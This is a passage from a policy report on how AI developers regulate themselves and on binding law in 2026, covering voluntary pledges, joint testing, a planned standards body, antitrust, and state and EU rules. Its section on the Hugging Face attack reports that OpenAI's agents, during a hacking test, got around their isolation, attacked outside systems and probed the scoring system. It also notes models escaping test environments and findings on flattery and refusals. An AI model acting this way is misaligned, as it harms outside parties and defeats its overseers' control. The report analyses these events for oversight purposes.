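The companies that signed the Paris call on 9 November promised more, but in vaguer language (full text in Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this was "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could argue that it was already keeping this promise even if it gave outside evaluators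 no more access than an ordinary customer.

Other parts could matter more if the signatories carry them out. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository of them, which would make it easier to compare developers. They also promised to share information about serious incidents and comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. How much that last promise requires depends on whether a country has such standards and how strict they are.

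The governments involved have published slightly different versions. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and says the declaration is still open to endorsements. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both mention an urgent need for results in "verification", which a secretive developer would probably like least, but the same sentence on the Canadian page omits the word.

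Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth. The call sets no shared limits on risk, so it is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to set its own limit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

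### Could a regulator enforce a promise?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how American consumer protection law might substitute for one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, can act against companies that deceive the public. If a company publicly promised an independent audit and never held one, the FTC could argue that it had misled its customers.

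The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before, but the process can be slow. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken promises about its users' privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

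ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive acts and could formally demand information. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the government's AI task force, so he should know what the companies have promised.

It is less clear how willing the FTC would be to bring a case. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to reconsider earlier cases that unduly burdened AI innovation, and the agency has set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC still pursues companies that make deceptive claims about their AI products, according to DiResta in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. A company that lied about having hired an auditor would therefore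 be a more likely target than one that hired a lenient auditor.

Vague wording would make many cases hard to win. In 1927 a federal inspector could measure whether an aircraft took off within 1,000 feet. But the AI companies have promised "robust" controls, and Cato asks which agency or document would define "robust". A company could also have a serious accident after an honest audit, without having deceived anyone.

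Enforcing promises may discourage companies from making useful ones. Suppose a promise to give outside testers four weeks with every new model would earn a company customer trust worth 5. If the promise also created a 10% chance of an FTC case costing 80, the expected cost would be 8, and the company would do better to promise only "appropriate" testing. A competitor that had promised nothing would not face this risk. Cato makes the related point that new developers would not be bound by an accord they never signed unless courts came to treat it as the industry-wide standard.

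Cato also worries that the government has too much discretion. The companies know their duties under the accord, but not whether a good audit would protect them from legal action or what penalties they might face. An administration could use this uncertainty against a company it disliked for other reasons.

### Which conditions held

Shared loss was stronger in 2026 than in 2023 because several companies' models had by then broken into other organisations' systems or escaped their test environments, and the FTC was investigating several developers at once. Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents, and each signed both 2026 agreements. This fits the prediction that the most exposed firms will be the most eager to join, but Meta had also disclosed an incident and did not sign the Paris call.

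The burden of the pledges was bearable, mainly because the companies could decide how strict to be. Responsible Care kept its members in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic also limited their burden by keeping the right to respond to competitors.

Each agreement had few parties, and the developers outside it were often important. The government may also have made smaller developers harder to recruit. In August 2026 it discussed its rules for frontier models with the largest companies and kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller labs, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

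The companies' conduct was hard to check because Wang and her colleagues could score only what companies chose to disclose, and the accord's auditors will report to each company's own directors. Signing brought almost no exclusive benefits, since a developer that signed nothing could still sell to the same customers. If the FTC began to enforce the promises, it would penalize companies that had signed, the opposite of what the theory recommends.

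The threat of legislation differed between the 2023 pledges and the accord. The 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises eventually. The accord's signatories accepted that turning its duties into law "may make sense", but the president they signed it with preferred self-policing. His task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, and Cato notes that some proposals in Congress resemble the accord.

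Maxwell and his co-authors would expect companies to promise less when a law seems less likely. The companies made their strictest promise in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act. They promised not to release a model that exceeded their limits. In 2026, when Washington was resisting new regulation, their promises mostly concerned procedures. This fits the theory, but by 2026 developers also had more to lose from delaying a release, which would have made them more cautious about what they signed regardless of what governments were planning.

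## Joint testing and a planned standards body among AI developers

In July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments, rival developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tested each other's models once. Those two companies and Google are also planning a standards body with a much larger role than the Forum.

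### What the Forum shares

The Forum publishes recommended practices and brings members' safety researchers together. It also helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them and dangerous new abilities. If one developer finds a trick that gets weapons advice out of its model, the others can check whether the trick works on theirs.

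Companies can easily warn each other about such tricks, and those that receive a warning usually gain by acting on it. Companies have more reason to hesitate before sharing news of a dangerous new ability, because describing it may reveal how far ahead they are.

The Forum cannot make a member run a particular test, show anyone the results or delay a model. As in the two-firm example, it could in theory encourage testing by withholding warnings from members that skipped it. But this would be risky, since a company that missed a warning might leave a serious flaw in a model that millions of people use.

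### Testing a rival's models in 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on 27 August. Each gave the other access through an API, which lets outside software use a model, and relaxed some of the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

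OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions but made more false statements.

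Anthropic tested for flattery, help with misuse, and attempts to avoid human oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

Each company published unflattering results about its own products, which it probably wouldn't have done if the exercise were purely promotional. But the results can't be used to rank the two companies. Each had developed its tests mainly on its own models, and Anthropic warned that it knew less about how to get the best out of OpenAI's. The tested models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, after the tests and before the results appeared.

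The companies remained wary of each other. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but it promised to keep allowing access for safety tests. The companies had no lasting agreement, so either could have ended the testing at any time.

### A contract that fell through

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to keep testing each other's models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep data from the tests.

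Accounts differ about what happened next. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary, but the original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, supports this version. Its headline uses the past tense, and it introduces the idea as one from "the recent past". Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December 2026, so the deal most likely failed.

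Even a signed contract would have done little to prevent a dangerous release, because a company would have examined its rival's model only after customers and criminals could use it. The main gains would have been a regular testing schedule and a second set of tests.

Ehsan suggests several reasons why the companies might have walked away, though no direct evidence supports any of them. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent this, but compliance would be hard to verify.

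Lawyers might worry more about liability. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, warned that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Suppose a model has a fault with a 2% chance of causing an accident. A court would award damages of 100 if the company had not known about the fault, but 400 if a rival had warned it in writing. Fixing the fault would cost 5.

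Without a warning, the company expects to pay 2 in damages. With one, it expects to pay 8, so it would rather spend 5 on the repair. The test makes the public safer but leaves the company 3 worse off, so its lawyers might advise against taking part. A company that accepts tests bears this cost while its competitors avoid it. Ehsan therefore thinks cross-testing will last only if a rule imposes it on everyone.

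### Hassabis's proposal and the Hugging Face attack

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further on 14 July 2026, proposing that the United States set up a body to examine the most capable models before launch. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that its funding should be substantial and come mostly from industry, partly to pay for the computing power that large tests require. He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public regulator.

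Two days later Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

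| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 14 July | Hassabis publishes his proposal |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower AI development |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms talks with Anthropic and Google about a standards body |
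| 24 September | The Information reports the planned body's name and launch date |

Hassabis published his proposal for a standards body before Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, so the attack can't have prompted the idea in the way Three Mile Island prompted the nuclear industry's standards body. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models a year earlier.

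The attack may still have persuaded the companies to act on the idea. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives it as one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting slower development, along with AI's growing ability to develop better AI. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, credits Hassabis's essay with prompting the companies' discussions. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the discussions began before Amodei's essay, but they could have started before or after the attack became public. If the three companies had already agreed to meet by 16 July, the attack would be much less likely to have been a cause.

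### What the planned authority would do

The working group has provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises four proposed functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises
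- accrediting independent auditors

The last two could help with problems that the government pledges left unresolved, such as the lack of a common standard for the auditors the White House accord requires.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, already does some of this work, but members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. Some wanted tests in addition to CAISI's but had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Britain's AI Security Institute could also do part of it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute invites developers to help write technical practices that could later become formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements. With several bodies to choose from, a developer might prefer the least demanding one.

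The group had also not settled who would belong. SAFA would write the criteria for which models need examination. Meta and many developers of open models were expected to stay outside the first round, but could fall under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would then have to meet rules they had not helped write.

Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Choosing from both parties might help the authority survive a change of government. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. He would therefore know the subject well but have ties to a company under examination. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

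The better reports describe SAFA as a plan, though some websites say it has already launched. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gives the companies' target for launching it as the end of 2026 or early 2027, and they do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the approach, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

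### The brokers' regulator as a model

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms but gets most of its power from federal law. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies kept this model after dropping federal oversight from their plan.

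| | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Approval of rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, approves most of them | No public body would have to approve them |
| Inspection | FINRA examines its members | The founders have not decided whether SAFA should run tests |
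| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, after which a firm can't lawfully serve the public | Not set out, but an expelled developer could still sell its models |

Expulsion from FINRA is close to losing a licence. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably can't hold that much power without government supervision. If SAFA gained a similar power to exclude companies from the market, it would probably need a public regulator above it too.

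FINRA's history suggests a way for a voluntary body to grow stronger. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939. Brokers did not have to join, but a 1938 law let members refuse to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a broker that stayed out had to buy on the same terms as the public. This was what Olson called a selective incentive. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

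AI developers could copy this by reserving something valuable for members. Google, for instance, rents computing power to other AI companies and could offer SAFA members better terms. But if developers jointly refused to supply outsiders, they would risk an antitrust lawsuit unless Congress permitted the refusal, as it did for the brokers.

Even FINRA's legal powers had gaps. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA said was outside its jurisdiction. A body that examined AI models only before their public release would have a similar gap. Its examinations would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test.

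### Meta, Nvidia and the White House

The three companies first sought a body with government backing. According to 李, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Stan instead reports that the draft lacked enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since Gold reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

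It is hard to say how much this opposition mattered. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", and he might have rejected the order without any advice from Meta. Afterwards, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it took further action, and the plan changed from a public body to a private one.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes both critics' arguments. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, without any public or private body in charge. Huang considers safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and fears that regulation would slow innovation. Their view has some merit, because a mistaken common standard could lead every developer to make the same error, but it doesn't address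 the free-rider problem.

Both also have commercial reasons to object. Meta would face rules that its competitors had helped write, and Nvidia might sell developers fewer chips if AI development slowed. Smaller companies have similar suspicions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

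### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

| Agreement among AI developers | Likely treatment under US law |
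|---|---|
| Share warnings about security flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Run common tests and publish the results | Usually lawful if each company still decides what to release |
| Accredit auditors | Usually lawful if the criteria are fair and open |
| Release no model that fails a common test | Uncertain, and dependent on how well the test measures safety |
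| Delay all new models for three months | Risky, because it restricts what customers can buy |
| Ask Congress together for a licensing law | Lawful, even if the law would hurt their competitors |

Joint testing gives customers information they would otherwise lack. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Much of the Forum's work seems to fit that description.

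A safety standard can be an illegal way to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of an influential fire safety code, so they packed the code association's meeting with people recruited to vote against it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of the steel companies could be liable. If SAFA's founders designed tests that smaller developers' models would fail for reasons unrelated to safety, Cohere could make a similar complaint.

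An agreement on the pace of development is harder to defend than joint testing. Suppose three developers each plan to release a model in March. If they test jointly, one might discover a fault and wait until April while the others go ahead. Under an agreement on pace, all three might wait until June even if every model passed its tests, and customers would lose three months' use of products that nobody had found dangerous.

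The developers could reply that competition itself makes AI unsafe, because it rewards companies for testing less. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that people who think competition is harmful in their industry must make that argument to Congress.

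A case about car pollution is even closer to an agreement to slow AI development. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting it. A judge might be more sympathetic to AI developers because they would be delaying the product that creates the danger rather than a safety improvement, but they would still be competitors agreeing to offer customers less.

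A company can slow down on its own without this antitrust problem. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, partly to better protect the model's weights. If competitors saw the delay and independently decided to slow down too, that would also generally be lawful. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this kind of pacing. But executives who publicly offer to pause if their rivals do may attract the attention of the FTC, which has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition.

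The White House's request that AI developers agree on standards among themselves gives them political cover but little legal protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that government officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said the scheme could have been lawful only if it had been approved in the way Congress had laid down.

The failure of the government-backed plan left the companies with more legal risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because the SEC supervised them, but SAFA would have no such supervisor. SAFA's founders could describe their plans to the Justice Department and ask whether it intended to sue. Even if the department said no, private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses.

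The developers would be safest if Congress granted them an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and would rather limit how the companies conduct safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption covers the pace of development generally, since companies could use it to delay products for commercial reasons. An exemption limited to testing would be less dangerous, though the developers don't need it as much.

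### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety work needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. He committed Anthropic to one measure immediately, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

These embedded evaluators could see much more than a rival with API access. They could check whether a company ran the tests it claimed to run, read about unpublished incidents, and examine models in training. As Fudenberg and Koh suggested, this could help rivals notice a change in conduct sooner, but only if the evaluators can tell somebody outside the company.

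They were soon negotiating over that right. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, although both had publicly promised editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major cuts.

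The details that help an evaluator judge a model's danger may also help a competitor copy the model. One proposal would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect secrets but make comparisons harder, since an evaluator who knows only one company can't easily tell whether its precautions are unusually weak. INPO, by contrast, borrowed many of its inspectors from other utilities, but those utilities mostly didn't compete with one another.

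The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first. It was still unclear in October who would pay evaluators in the long run, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Most evaluators are small non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, with far less money than the companies they examine.

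An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who appoints and pays auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories that had to hire their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and occasionally checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory's pollution was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Still, a promising way to apply the lesson would be for SAFA to assign evaluators and pay them from a fund collected from its members.

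Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators.

By early December, Anthropic was working with evaluators who had inside access, according to InfoCom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every developer. Such a law would remove one disadvantage of Anthropic's offer, which exposes the company to scrutiny its competitors can refuse.

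### Which conditions held

SAFA has only three founders, so they can negotiate easily and watch one another. But their agreement would be difficult to keep if the standards slowed their releases, because Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could then take their customers.

The loss that all the developers faced after the Hugging Face attack doesn't explain well which of them supported the authority. Google proposed it without having disclosed an incident like OpenAI's, while Meta opposed it despite having disclosed one. Google may have more to lose from a collapse in public trust, though Meta has a lot to lose too.

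The direct cost of joint testing was bearable, since the 2025 exercise needed only some staff time and access to models already on sale. The risks of exposing secrets and incurring liability were larger, and may have ended the 2026 contract talks. Developers could only partly check each other's conduct, because API access shows how a rival's model behaves but not how the rival trains it or uses it internally. Embedded evaluators could fill this gap if the companies let them report freely.

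SAFA was weakest on exclusive benefits. Companies outside it would lose nothing definite, although its accreditation of auditors might become valuable if insurers or large customers began to ask for it. Congress gave the brokers' association such a benefit from the beginning.

New regulation became more likely while the companies were planning. In September the White House was resisting new rules, so fear of an imminent federal law probably does not explain why the talks began. By December, Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Australian plan for binding rules and a new regulator. Amodei is asking for a law, so not all the founders want to avoid one. OpenAI has called for international standards but, as Rai reports, does not want them to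 become licensing requirements automatically. One founder could therefore support a private authority as a step towards regulation, and another as a way to limit it.

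## AI developers and binding law: licences, audits and the EU code

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke their licences. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

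OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risks, or about what Washington would accept. But its request in 2026 could be much weaker than Altman's in 2023, because mandatory rules can make a developer test its models and publish the results without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

### What a licence would require

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out a fuller design in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted safety standards, a way for regulators to learn what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the findings to decide whether to release it, and keep watching for problems afterwards. Licensing was the strictest enforcement method the paper considered.

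An authority licensing the training of a model could judge only the company, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. The authority might ask how the company protects its weights from thieves, how often it will test the model during training and what result would make the company stop. An authority licensing a release could examine the finished model.

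The main argument for licensing is that a penalty after an accident may come too late, especially if the developer has published the weights and can't get them back. A licence also binds careless companies, so careful ones don't lose customers to them.

The main argument against licensing is that the authority will make mistakes. Suppose 2 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and the authority's tests catch 90% of those but also fail 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 applications, it would block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones on average. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. This is easier to believe of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than of one whose worst fault is bad legal advice.

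Licensing also costs a small developer a larger share of its income. The authority has to decide which models need a licence, and most proposals base this on the amount of computing used in training. That is easy to measure, but it becomes a less reliable guide to danger as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. At the 2023 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

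The most far-reaching current proposal comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan, which borrows from the regulation of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The plan would also stop companies from owning both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them, so a developer could oppose it without objecting to safety tests. The plan doesn't define "AI company", and Jayapal has not yet turned it into a bill.

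### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would not have required developers to obtain a licence.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules instead of the states. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it singled out large, expensive models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

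Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
| Dangerous models | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
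| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying it would formalize what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to testing by the federal government.

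SB 53 left out the SB 1047 duties most likely to delay a release or cost a lot of money. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum first fine would have been at least $10 million. Under SB 53, a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the heavier duties begin, risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of its revenue.

Developers have supported some legislation that adds to their existing obligations. SB 53 lets California's attorney general punish a company that breaks its own published plan, which nobody could easily do under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's guarded support for SB 1047 also shows that a leading developer could tolerate a ban on dangerous releases. The politics had also changed by 2025. Congress had just refused to block state AI laws, so companies that would have preferred no law could expect some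 state to pass one.

### Why companies signed the EU code, or didn't

In Europe the law came first. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model there to document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

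The European Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to obeying these rules. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the safety chapter writes down how it will manage risks, evaluates each model, brings in independent evaluators in most cases and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it.

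This is weaker than a licence because the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve its report. But the Commission can later order the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power the voluntary accord didn't give the White House.

Signing the code is useful because it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is obeying the Act, which also binds companies that don't sign. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more questions. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act let the Commission start imposing them in August 2026.

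More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but the large Chinese developers had not. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it may have feared that signing would commit it to duties that a court would never have found in the law.

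xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Its objection was therefore to rules on training data, and safety testing was the part it could accept. Keohane expected a body that covers several issues to make agreement easier, because members can trade concessions. For xAI the bundle was an obstacle, and the Commission got a signature on safety only because companies could sign the chapters separately.

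### Auditing a developer, approving an auditor, licensing a model

American states have begun to add outside checks to laws like California's SB 53. According to Tam's *United States*, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. California had dropped an audit requirement, which Illinois is now bringing back, although companies have more than a year to prepare.

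Like SB 1047, the New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's, though New York gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Two California bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence, and would have let the public file complaints about them. Neither bill would have let the state decide which models developers could release.

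These proposals are easy to confuse because lawmakers use words like "licensing" and "certification" for several of them.

| What the government requires | Example | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| An audit of the developer | Illinois SB 315 | The problem is on record, and the company may have to fix it or pay a fine |
| Approval of the auditor | California AB 1405 | The auditor loses work, and the developer hires another |
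| A licence for the company | Jayapal's charter | The company can't operate |
| A licence for the model | Anderljung and colleagues' strictest option | The developer can't train or release that model |

Requiring audits and approving auditors work best together. If a law requires an audit without saying who is qualified to do it, developers may buy lenient audits. Approving auditors does little if no developer has to hire one. SB 813 tried to solve this by offering certified developers a defence in court instead of requiring certification. Companies with poor safety records might have valued that defence most, so the quality of the certifying bodies would have been very important.

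### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has come closest of any bill in Congress to combining these checks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a much broader draft they published on 4 June.

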